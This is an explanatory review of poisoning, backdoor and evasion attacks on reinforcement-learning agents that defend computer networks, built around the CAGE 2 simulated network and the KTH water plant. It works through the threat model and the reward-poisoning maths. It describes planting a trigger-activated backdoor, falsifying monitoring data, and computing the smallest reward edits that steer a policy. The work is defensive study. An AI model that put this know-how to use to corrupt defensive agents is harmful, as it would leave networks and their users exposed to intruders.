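# Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Cyber Defence

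## Network defence agents trained by reinforcement learning

A defensive agent is a program that observes a computer network and chooses protective actions by itself. It may inspect a suspicious machine, set up a decoy, remove an intruder from a server or reset the server to a clean configuration. Ordinary intrusion detection software only raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack et al., 2023), a joint report by CSET at Georgetown University and CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute, uses the war in Ukraine to show why waiting for a person may be too slow. Engineers had analysed the data-wiping malware HermeticWiper within hours of its discovery, but it was still disabling computers at least a month into the conflict.

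Researchers usually build these agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward and a neural network chooses or values its actions. The agent learns its rules over many simulated intrusions, rather than having them written by a programmer, and stores them as numbers in the network, where planted behaviour is hard to spot. An attacker can corrupt what the agent learns from during training or feed it misleading observations afterwards.

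### The CAGE 2 network

Much of the published work uses one small simulated network from CAGE 2, the second in a series of public contests called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. Contestants submitted defensive agents, and the organisers ran them against simulated intruders in CybORG, an open-source simulator. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results.

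The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains that the firewalls allow no direct path from the first subnet to the third, so every intruder has to go through the second.

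A red agent attacks the network and a blue agent defends it. The red agent starts each episode with root access (full administrator control) on one user machine, and the blue agent cannot evict it from that machine. To spread further, the red agent discovers the machines in a subnet, lists the services on one of them, exploits a weak service and escalates its access to root. On the operational server, it can then perform the Impact action, which disrupts the factory's operations.

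The red agents follow scripts. B_line is given the network layout in advance and heads to the operational server in the fewest steps. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain root on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third red agent takes no action, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

The blue agent picks one action per step. Monitor checks the whole network, while Analyse examines a single machine in detail. Eight decoy actions each put a different fake service on a machine, and any attempt to exploit a fake service fails. Remove evicts an intruder who has not yet reached root. Restore removes even an intruder with root access by resetting the machine to its initial configuration, but this disrupts its users. Every action except Monitor and doing nothing targets one of 13 machines, so the agent has 145 choices in total.

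### States, rewards and values

The state is a complete description of the network at one step, including which machines the red agent has found, which it has exploited, and where it has root. The blue agent receives only an observation, a list of numbers describing the network. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the agent that won the first CAGE contest, which used the same network. Its observation had 52 bits, four for each machine. Two recorded whether the red agent had scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two encoded the red agent's level of access, which could be "unknown".

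Theorists describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a set of states, actions, rewards, probabilities of moving between states, and a function $O(o \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$ after action $a$. Evasion attacks exploit the difference between the state $s$ and the observation $o$.

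A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$. For each observation, the network typically assigns a probability to every action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

The reward is the number that tells the agent during training how good a step was. In CAGE 2 it is never positive:

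$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here $h$ is the number of hosts on which the red agent has root, and $s$ is the number of servers on which it has root; $b$ is 1 if the blue agent used Restore on that step, and $m$ is 1 if the red agent succeeded with Impact on the operational server. Subtracting 1 from $h$ excludes the foothold, which the blue agent cannot remove. Suppose the red agent has root on its foothold, two other hosts and one enterprise server, and the blue agent restores something. The penalty for that step is 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2. If the red agent also has root on the operational server and disrupts it on that step, the penalty rises to 13.2, and the 10 for Impact applies again on every later step where Impact succeeds. The formula gives little weight to user machines. Each compromised one adds only 0.1 per step, so restoring it takes ten steps to offset the penalty for using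 Restore, unless doing so also stops the intruder from moving on.

The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones. Training looks for the weights that make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10 that is 50 steps away counts as about 6 now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as about 0.05, so the agent would have almost no reason to prepare for it.

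A value function predicts the return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. Textbook formulas use $s$ throughout, but a defensive agent has only its observation to use in place of the state.

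### What the scores mean

A contest score is the plain sum of rewards over an episode of 30, 50 or 100 steps, so 0 is perfect. Foley and Highnam's winning agent averaged these scores over 1,000 episodes of each kind in the first contest:

| Red agent | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| Meander | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
| Sleep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

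Even the worst figure, −8.09, is less than the price of one successful Impact.

The agent consists of two specialists, each trained against one red agent, and a controller that picks between them at every step. Foley and Highnam also tested the specialists alone. The one trained against B_line scored −10.80 against B_line and −61.05 against Meander. The one trained against Meander scored −7.06 against Meander and −38.52 against B_line. The two red agents target the same server on the same network and differ only in their route, so a good score against one scripted red agent is weak evidence of how the defender will perform against another.

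Hierarchical designs of this sort also did best in CAGE 2. The top entry in Kiely and colleagues' published table scored about −14 against B_line and −17 against Meander over 100 steps. The two contests cannot be compared directly, because CAGE 2 gave the blue agent many more actions and the organisers fixed two bugs in the CAGE 2 code after entries closed.

### How DQN and PPO learn

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns action values. Its network takes an observation and returns an estimate of $Q$ for every action. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives. It stores each step in a large memory as a record of the observation, the action, the reward and the observation that followed. The training program then draws random batches from this memory and moves each estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards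 a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{-}(o',a')$$

$Q^{-}$ is an older copy of the same network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. Suppose the agent restores a server and receives a reward of −1, and the older copy estimates the value of the best next action as −4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $-1 + 0.99 \times (-4) = -4.96$. If the network had predicted −7, the update slightly raises its estimate for Restore in that situation.

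PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy directly. It trains two networks: an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates $V$. The agent plays for a while with its current policy and stores what happened. The program compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's forecast, which gives an estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, and then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Large jumps can wreck a policy, so PPO limits them:

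$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the training objective any further. After a few passes over the batch, the program discards it and the agent collects a new one.

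The two methods therefore keep experience for different lengths of time. DQN can reuse a false record from its memory in many updates until newer records replace it. In PPO, a false record directly affects only one batch, but it also affects later batches indirectly because the altered policy collects them. PPO dominates the CAGE contests. Foley and Highnam chose it, with an added bonus for exploring uncertain situations, after it did better in training than several other methods, including a distributed form of DQN.

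The resulting networks are tiny. The largest one in the agent that won CAGE 2 has 62 inputs, 64 hidden units and 36 outputs, which gives 6,372 weights and offsets in total. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up about 25 kilobytes. A file of that size is easy to copy, inspect by computer or replace, though a person cannot tell how the agent will behave by reading the numbers.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

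Poisoning corrupts what the agent learns from, so that training produces a worse policy or one the attacker chose. If someone with access to the CAGE 2 training run raised the penalty for Restore from 1 to 20, PPO would optimise the false rewards exactly as it would the true ones. The trained agent would then leave intruders on the enterprise servers because the penalty for resetting a server was too high during training. A tester who runs the agent against B_line has a fair chance of noticing damage this crude, because it shows in ordinary play.

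A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the observation. Poisoned training is a common way to plant one, so the terms "poisoning" and "backdoor" often overlap. Suppose the trigger is a scan of three particular user machines and no others. The agent might match the contest winner in every test, but when an intruder makes that scan, the matching bits in the observation are set and the agent repeatedly chooses Monitor while the intruder moves on to the operational server. Good test scores are therefore not evidence against a backdoor unless the tests include the trigger.

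An evasion attack changes what the agent observes and leaves the agent itself unmodified. An intruder with root access to an enterprise server can alter the monitoring software's reports so that the four bits for that server match those of an untouched machine. Given this false observation, the policy reasonably does not choose Restore. Clean training data and untampered code, which would have prevented the poisoned reward, do not protect against evasion.

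### How near such agents are to use

In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. They judged existing agents rudimentary compared with the complexity of real networks and expected autonomous cyber defence to take years to achieve. A year later Palmer and colleagues still considered the full problem an open challenge, because standard methods scale badly to the number of states and actions in a real network and an adversary will look for weaknesses in a policy.

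Britain has since moved this work into more realistic trials. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) set up a four-year programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), to develop self-defending and self-recovering military platforms and networks. The consultancy Frazer-Nash delivers the agents and the defence contractor QinetiQ evaluates them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. In one trial, the developers trained agents in a simulator, PrimAITE, and QinetiQ moved the best of them to a more realistic environment, PalisAIDE. Both imitated a military communication network with ordinary users and two types of attacker. QinetiQ measured how far the users could still carry out their missions and checked whether the agent did harm when nobody was attacking.

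QinetiQ reported in April 2025 that the move had exposed differences in how the two environments were set up, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. It gave no scores, but said deployment would still require a framework for accepting agents into service, better teamwork with human operators, and tools for fitting agents into operational systems. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) was more positive, describing several concepts as "now exploitable to support human cyber defenders". However, Frazer-Nash is a supplier assessing its own programme, and supporting human defenders is less demanding than acting alone.

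*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), a more recent paper from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, describes an agent trained to protect operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control industrial processes. The plant has three supervisory hosts, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each supervisory host and one for each controller. It can then do nothing, reset one host, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component and changes its address and credentials, and it may briefly interrupt the plant.

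The agent is trained to minimise a penalty. A tank under the attacker's influence adds 10 per step. A host adds 0.2 once the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 after a successful exploit, and 3.5 when the attacker has learned how it controls the tanks. Resetting a host adds 2 and resetting a process adds 3, so the full reset adds 12.

The best of the KTH agents estimates how far an intruder has got, because the six packet counts do not show this directly. A particle filter keeps 500 guesses about the full state and updates them at every step using the new counts. For each part of the system, the agent calculates the share of guesses in which, say, an exploit has compromised the first host, and passes these shares to a policy trained with PPO. Le and Stadler trained the policy in simulation and tested it on an emulated plant, in which real industrial protocols ran between software containers. In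 20 episodes against each of three attacker strategies, its costs were close to those of an agent trained with full access to the state.

That result rests on favourable assumptions. The filter contains a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, so the agent starts with a description of its opponent. Le and Stadler collected 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days, but a full observation model would have needed around 100 million, so they used a simpler one in which traffic depends only on the attacker's current action. They did not study other plants or other types of attack, and they left operational safety and a trial on an industrial testbed for future work.

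Neither programme reports an agent in charge of a live network, and the British authorities advise against depending on one yet. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon considers agentic defence, in which AI systems act on their own, not ready to be relied on. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a wrong move can take down the system it was meant to protect. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because CybORG computes rewards from the simulator's true state, and a live network provides no such reward.

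Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and judging any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he still wants more research into how to prove that an action is low-risk.

Many new defensive products use language models rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated network. One example is the UK's planned Cyber Shield, which Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes as a national defence system for critical infrastructure. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that it will use frontier AI, the most capable general models. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of tests in cyber defence, describes such models as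 narrow components that scan code for vulnerabilities, with a human expert involved in anything important. These models read text and have vastly more parameters than the CAGE 2 winner, which has 6,372 and takes a fixed list of numbers as input. Attacks that succeed against that small policy, and defences that protect it, may not work on language models.

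## Setting out what an attacker can reach, know and want

No one can secure a defensive agent against every conceivable attacker, so the first step is to write a threat model, which describes the attackers the agent has to withstand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) say this description should cover the attacker's objective, available attacks and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses similar categories and adds the stage of learning at which an attack happens. For a network, the threat model also needs to estimate how much effort each attack would take and how much it would reveal, because a careless intruder may lose access.

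### What the attacker can change

During training, an agent receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, and an attacker may tamper with any of these. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) adds two more targets, the environment and the memory in which an agent such as DQN stores past steps. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the policy. An attacker who can edit the training code can alter all of the signals at once, and one who can overwrite the stored weights can replace the agent. Suppliers and insiders are the most likely to have that access.

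Whether an attack is poisoning or evasion depends on when it happens. False observations poison an agent while it is learning and mislead it once it is deployed. Rewards matter only during learning, so if the operators freeze a CAGE 2 agent's weights after training, access to the reward calculation is then useless to an attacker. An agent that kept learning on a live network would need a reward estimated from logs and alerts, so an intruder who could falsify those could poison it from inside the network.

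Tampering with actions also corrupts training. Behzadan and Munir point out that the agent then records the action it chose with the consequences of a different one. If an intruder blocks a Restore command, for example, the agent may learn that restoring a server achieves nothing. Huang and colleagues found few studies of attacks on actions, or of attacks that jam a signal instead of falsifying it. This gap matters because an intruder may find it easier to block a message than to forge a convincing one.

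### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the agent's weights and training method, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Behzadan and Munir treat knowledge of the environment separately. B_line has this kind of knowledge because it is given a map of the CAGE 2 network in advance, but neither B_line nor Meander uses any knowledge of the defender's policy.

Many real attackers would fall somewhere between white-box and black-box. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) therefore specifies separately whether the attacker has the training data, knows which features the detector uses, knows the trained model and can see its output. An intrusion detector's output may be hidden from the attacker, but a defensive agent's actions reveal some of its decisions. For example, an intruder who suddenly loses root access on a server can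 guess that the agent chose Restore.

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* that keeping the defender's model secret is not an effective countermeasure, though their experiment covered only poisoning. They tested a black-box attacker on an emulated network of 100 nodes, of which it could see 34 in one setup and 51 in the other. The attacker trained a substitute agent on the visible part of the network and used it to decide which readings to falsify while the real defender was learning. The substitute used a variant of DQN, but the attack also damaged a defender trained with A3C, an actor-critic method. Attacks were generally more effective when the attacker could see more nodes.

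### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to make the agent worse in general, to obtain one particular wrong action, or to plant control that stays dormant until needed. The difference shows in what the attacker tries to change:

- General degradation lowers the expected return $J(\theta)$, so ordinary test scores fall.
- A chosen wrong action $a^\dagger$ requires a high probability $\pi(a^\dagger \mid \tilde o)$ for the altered observation $\tilde o$ at the moment that matters. The average score may hardly move.
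- Dormant control keeps $J(\theta)$ close to that of a clean agent, but makes $\pi(a^\dagger \mid o)$ high whenever $o$ contains the trigger.

The wrong action can also be an unnecessary response. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes attackers who tamper with monitoring data so that automated defences overreact. In CAGE 2, an intruder who tricked the agent into using Restore on all 100 steps of an episode would lower the agent's score by 100 points, the same penalty as for ten successful Impacts, without ever leaving the foothold.

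An attacker may also want to steal the policy. Behzadan and Munir list the policy's confidentiality as a separate security requirement, partly because a stolen policy is valuable and partly because it helps with later attacks. An intruder who copies the weights can practise attacks on the copy without raising alarms when they fail.

### What each change costs or reveals

Behzadan and Munir describe the attacker's limits as a budget, which caps how many changes the attacker can make in one step and how often they can make them. Early attacks on game-playing agents altered every observation. Behzadan and Munir report Lin and colleagues' objection that this may be impractical and easy to detect.

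Attackers also risk detection while gathering information, because frequent probing of an intrusion detector can trigger alerts (*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, 2025).

The difficulty of poisoning depends heavily on the attacker's access. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes CAGE 2 defenders trained for 500,000 steps, so corrupting 1% of that experience means altering 5,000 steps. Someone who controls the training machine could do that quietly, but an outsider who had to provoke 5,000 false readings would probably attract attention.

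A smaller change can do more damage than a larger one. In one comparison, Han and colleagues let the attacker raise false alarms on only six nodes. One false alarm and one hidden compromise per step did more harm than two of each, because the smaller change was likely to poison more training steps.

### Why network observations are harder to falsify

Researchers developed most of these attacks on images and Atari games. An image attack can change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The bits in a CAGE 2 observation cannot be changed slightly, because each is either 0 or 1. Han and colleagues had the same problem with binary node readings. They could not use the usual gradient methods, which calculate a small change to every input, so they searched the nodes for the most damaging false readings.

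Network observations also come from many places. An intruder can cause some values, for instance by scanning a machine so that its scan bit switches on. Root access may let the intruder suppress others by editing the machine's logs. Readings from sensors and machines beyond the intruder's control stay out of reach. Zhang and colleagues write this limit as

$$\tilde T_t = T_t + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t^i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin C, \qquad \frac{|C|}{d} \le \kappa$$

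Here $T_t$ is the true list of $d$ readings at step $t$, $\tilde T_t$ is the list the defender receives, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change. $C$ is the set of readings the attacker controls, and $\kappa$ is the largest share of readings that $C$ may cover. With 52 bits, four per machine, an attacker who controls one machine's readings controls 4/52 of the total, or about 8%.

Zhang and colleagues also cap the delay an attacker can add to a reading, the share of historical records it can poison, and the size of $\delta_t$. With binary data, a cap on the largest single change either forbids every bit flip or allows all of them, because each flip changes a bit by exactly 1. A cap on the sum of the changes is more useful because it limits the number of flips.

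The readings also depend on one another. In the KTH water plant, an exploit that crosses from one subnet to another raises both the packet count between the subnets and the packet count for the targeted host. An intruder who hides only one increase leaves the two counts inconsistent. The traffic must also still carry out the intrusion, which rules out many changes that would otherwise fool the agent.

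*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) uses the term "side-effect features" for the extra changes that appear when an attacker turns altered numbers back into a working object. These changes can undo the deception. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that most direct uses of gradient-based attacks fail because altered numbers are hard to translate into real packets.

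However, restricting the attacker to a few readings does not make a system safe. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that attacks on classifiers succeeded slightly less than 50% of the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features out of 41. That figure counts altered lists of numbers, some of which might not correspond to traffic that still works. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its tests, which freeze every feature the attacker cannot directly control but allow fractional packet counts and do not check that the attack keeps working.

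The argument that evasion is impractical is strongest for readings computed from packets. It is much weaker for a log on a compromised machine, because an intruder with root can edit the entry directly without reshaping any traffic. A CAGE 2 observation could draw on both kinds of source, so a threat model should record where each bit comes from.

### Where the agent runs

Where the agent runs changes what an attacker can reach. Lohn and colleagues warn that an agent on the routers or computers it defends would probably be easy to steal and reverse engineer. It would also have to be small enough not to exhaust those devices' resources. An agent in a separate data centre is easier to protect and can be larger, but an attacker has more opportunities to interfere with its messages to and from the network.

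Each choice can undermine a different assumption made by Zhang and colleagues. They assume that the attacker cannot modify the defender's software while it runs, which is hard to guarantee on a machine where an intruder may gain root access. They also assume that data from at least one trustworthy monitoring source always reaches the agent. That assumption fails if an intruder controls a remote agent's only network link. Operators could add a second link or a simple local fallback, but both add equipment to secure.

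The dilemma largely does not arise in CAGE 2. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the defender's machine as isolated, and the scripted red agents have no action for stealing the policy or cutting its communications. An operator therefore cannot use contest scores to choose between the two placements.

### A threat table for the CAGE 2 defender

The table covers a hypothetical deployment of the CAGE 2 defender on a real network with the same layout, where software on each machine reports that machine's four bits.

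| Access point | Who could hold it | What it permits | Attack that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from one machine | Intruder with root there | Changing up to 4 of the 52 bits | Evasion, or poisoning if the reports feed later training |
| Ordinary network activity | Any intruder with a foothold | Switching on scan or exploit bits through real activity | Evasion, or activation of a backdoor |
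| Links to and from the agent | Intruder on the network path | Delaying, dropping or replaying observations and commands | Evasion, or blocked responses |
| Visible responses | Intruder who watches which machines the agent resets | Inferring parts of the policy | Preparation for black-box evasion |
| Reward calculation or stored experience | Insider, or intruder on the training machine | Changing penalties or past records | Poisoning, including a backdoor |
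| Simulator and training code | Supplier or insider | Changing observations, rewards and actions together | Poisoning, including a backdoor |
| Stored weights, read access | Insider, or intruder on the agent's machine | Copying the policy | Preparation for white-box evasion |
| Stored weights, write access | Insider in the release process, or intruder on the agent's machine | Replacing the policy | Sabotage or a backdoor, without poisoned training |

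The contest covers only a small part of this table. Its red agents affect the observation through ordinary intrusion activity and never forge a report or tamper with the training process.

### How a wrong assumption spoils a test

Suppose a tester assumes the intruder controls only the reports from the foothold. The intruder can then change four bits, which allows $2^4 = 16$ versions of each observation. The tester tries all 16 at every step, and the agent always responds sensibly.

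This result holds only for the start of an intrusion. An intruder with root on the operational server will typically control at least three machines, and so up to 12 bits, or 23% of the observation. The tester has tried only 16 of the 4,096 versions of the observation that those bits allow, and a wrong action at this stage could lose 10 points per step.

The source of the bits matters just as much. If a separate network sensor supplies the scan and exploit bits, root on three machines gives the intruder free control of only six bits, or 64 combinations. The intruder could still switch on some of the other six by scanning or exploiting machines, but could not switch them off.

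Assuming too capable an attacker causes the opposite error, overstating the threat. A test that lets the attacker flip any five of the 52 bits allows about 2.6 million combinations, many of them involving machines the intruder has not reached. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that success rates measured on altered numbers systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. A team relying on such a test might reject a sound agent or spend its effort on attacks nobody could carry out.

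Even the black-box attacker of Han and colleagues had an advantage of this kind. It could make at most eight nodes falsely appear compromised and two falsely appear clean, but the researchers chose those nodes by running the attack without restrictions and seeing which ones it picked most often. A real intruder may not get such a trial run and has to work with whichever machines it has compromised.

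Leaving out a whole row of the table is worse, because a team that wrongly trusts its training code may test thousands of misleading observations and never look for a backdoor. The team also makes assumptions about how the attacker ordinarily behaves. *Trident* (2026) reports that defenders trained for CAGE 4, a later contest in the series, performed far worse against a new attack policy than against the default red agent.

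## Poisoning the rewards and observations an agent learns from

A defensive agent learns from records of individual steps. If an attacker changes a record before the training program uses it, the program still computes the update correctly, but from false data.

In DQN, a false reward shifts the target that training sets for an action's estimated value. If the record for restoring a server shows −10 instead of −1, the target falls by 9, and training lowers the estimated value of Restore. A false next observation distorts the rest of the target, which is the estimated value of what follows. If that observation shows a clean network while the intruder still holds a server, the agent learns to value its action as if it had removed the intruder. With enough false records, the agent estimates a higher value for a bad action than for a good one and so prefers the bad action. In PPO, false rewards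 also give bad actions a positive advantage, and training makes those actions more likely.

Errors also spread, since the value of each situation depends on the situations that follow it. Huang and colleagues describe a limit on this spread, which Huang and Zhu proved for Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds:

$$\lVert \tilde Q^* - Q^* \rVert \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \tilde c - c \rVert$$

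Here $c$ is the true cost (the negative of the reward), $\tilde c$ is the falsified cost, and $Q^*$ and $\tilde Q^*$ are the values the agent learns from each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, changing every cost by 0.1 can move a learned value by at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same change can move a value by up to 10, which equals the penalty for one successful Impact in CAGE 2. An agent that plans further ahead may therefore be easier to mislead with small changes. Huang and Zhu also showed that an attacker may need to falsify costs in only a small subset of states to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen.

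### A worked example

Suppose an agent suspects that an intruder controls a host, and it can either isolate the host or wait. Isolating the host gives a reward of −1 because service is lost. Waiting has a 40% chance of giving a reward of −10 and otherwise gives 0, for an average of −4, so the agent should isolate the host.

Now an attacker changes a fraction $e$ of the isolation records so that they show a cost of 10. The average recorded cost of isolation becomes

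$$(1-e)\times 1 + e \times 10 = 1 + 9e$$

This exceeds 4 once $e$ is more than one third. If isolation makes up 6% of the data, the attacker has to alter just over 2% of all records. In a training run of 500,000 steps, that is about 10,000 of the 30,000 isolation records.

The attacker could instead make waiting look less harmful, but this would take far more work. The average loss from waiting falls below 1 only when the attacker erases more than three quarters of the recorded losses. If waiting makes up the other 94% of the data, that means altering over 28% of all records. Actions that an agent seldom takes are easier to poison because there are fewer genuine records to outweigh the false ones. Once isolation looks worse, an agent that is still learning also tries it less often and collects less of the experience that would correct the mistake.

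### The smallest change that produces a chosen policy

An attacker with access to stored training data can calculate the smallest change to it that would make an agent learn a particular policy. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) formulates this as an optimisation problem. The victim uses a fixed batch of records to estimate the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can read the whole batch, knows how the victim learns, and may change any reward, but leaves the states and actions unchanged.

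Let $r^0$ be the list of true rewards, $r$ the altered list and $\pi^\dagger$ the policy the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha$$

subject to three conditions:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}\,\{\,r_t : t\in T_{s,a}\,\}$$

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)$$

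The first condition reproduces the victim's estimate of each reward, the average over $T_{s,a}$, the records of action $a$ in state $s$. The second uses the victim's estimated probabilities $\hat P$ to compute the value of taking each action and then following the attacker's policy. The third makes the attacker's action better than every alternative by a margin $\varepsilon$.

The number $\alpha$ determines how the attacker measures the size of the change, and it strongly affects what the attack looks like. Take 100 records from the worked example, 6 for isolation and 94 for waiting, and treat the margin as negligible:

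| What the attacker minimises | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|
| Total change ($\alpha=1$) | Add 18 in total to the isolation costs, for instance 9 to each of two records |
| Root of the summed squares ($\alpha=2$) | Add 2.82 to every isolation cost and subtract 0.18 from every waiting cost |
| Largest single change ($\alpha=\infty$) | Add 1.5 to every isolation cost and subtract 1.5 from every waiting cost |

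A search for extreme values might find only the first attack, but the other two make some waiting costs negative, which a simple range check would catch.

Ma and colleagues proved that a solution exists for every target policy when the victim keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. They also bounded its cost:

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,\bigl(\min_{s,a}|T_{s,a}|\bigr)^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \lVert r^*-r^0\rVert_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

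$T$ is the number of records, $r^*$ is the altered list with the smallest total change, and $\Delta$ measures how much worse the target policy is than the best one, including the margin. In the worked example, $\Delta$ is 3 and there are no future rewards to discount, so the bounds for the total change are 9 and 150. The true minimum is 18. Both bounds use only the clean data, so a defender can calculate them too and see which bad policies would take the least change to induce.

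The proof needs a finite table of states and at least one record of every action in every state. A CAGE 2 agent with 52 bits of input cannot meet this condition, because those bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. It instead uses a neural network to generalise between observations, so changing the rewards in one situation also affects its behaviour in others.

Ma and colleagues found a restriction of this kind in their second victim, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics. The attacker can only make this controller adopt policies that would be optimal for some cost function of the kind it uses. The attacker can still do harm within that limit. Huang and colleagues describe how small changes to the rewards steered a simulated vehicle to a position the attacker had chosen.

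### Which problems attackers can poison cheaply

An attacker who tampers while the agent is still learning can respond to what the agent does. This can require far fewer changes than editing a finished dataset, because the attacker can falsify rewards only when the agent doesn't take the desired action. As the agent learns the policy the attacker wants, it deviates less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify.

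*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when this strategy succeeds in linear Markov decision processes, where a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action. The reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$ for some list of weights $w$, and the probabilities of moving between states are also linear in the features. The paper calls a problem attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of training episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

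To test a problem, they look for false weights $w^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible advantage $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,w^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

$$Q_{w^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{w^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon \quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top w^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top w,\qquad \lVert w^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d$$

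The conditions apply at every stage of an episode and in every state that the target policy visits. The equality means that the attacker changes nothing when the agent follows the target policy. The last condition limits the size of the weights, where $d$ is the number of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that the problem is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive. Otherwise, a successful attack requires an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard, unprotected learning algorithm.

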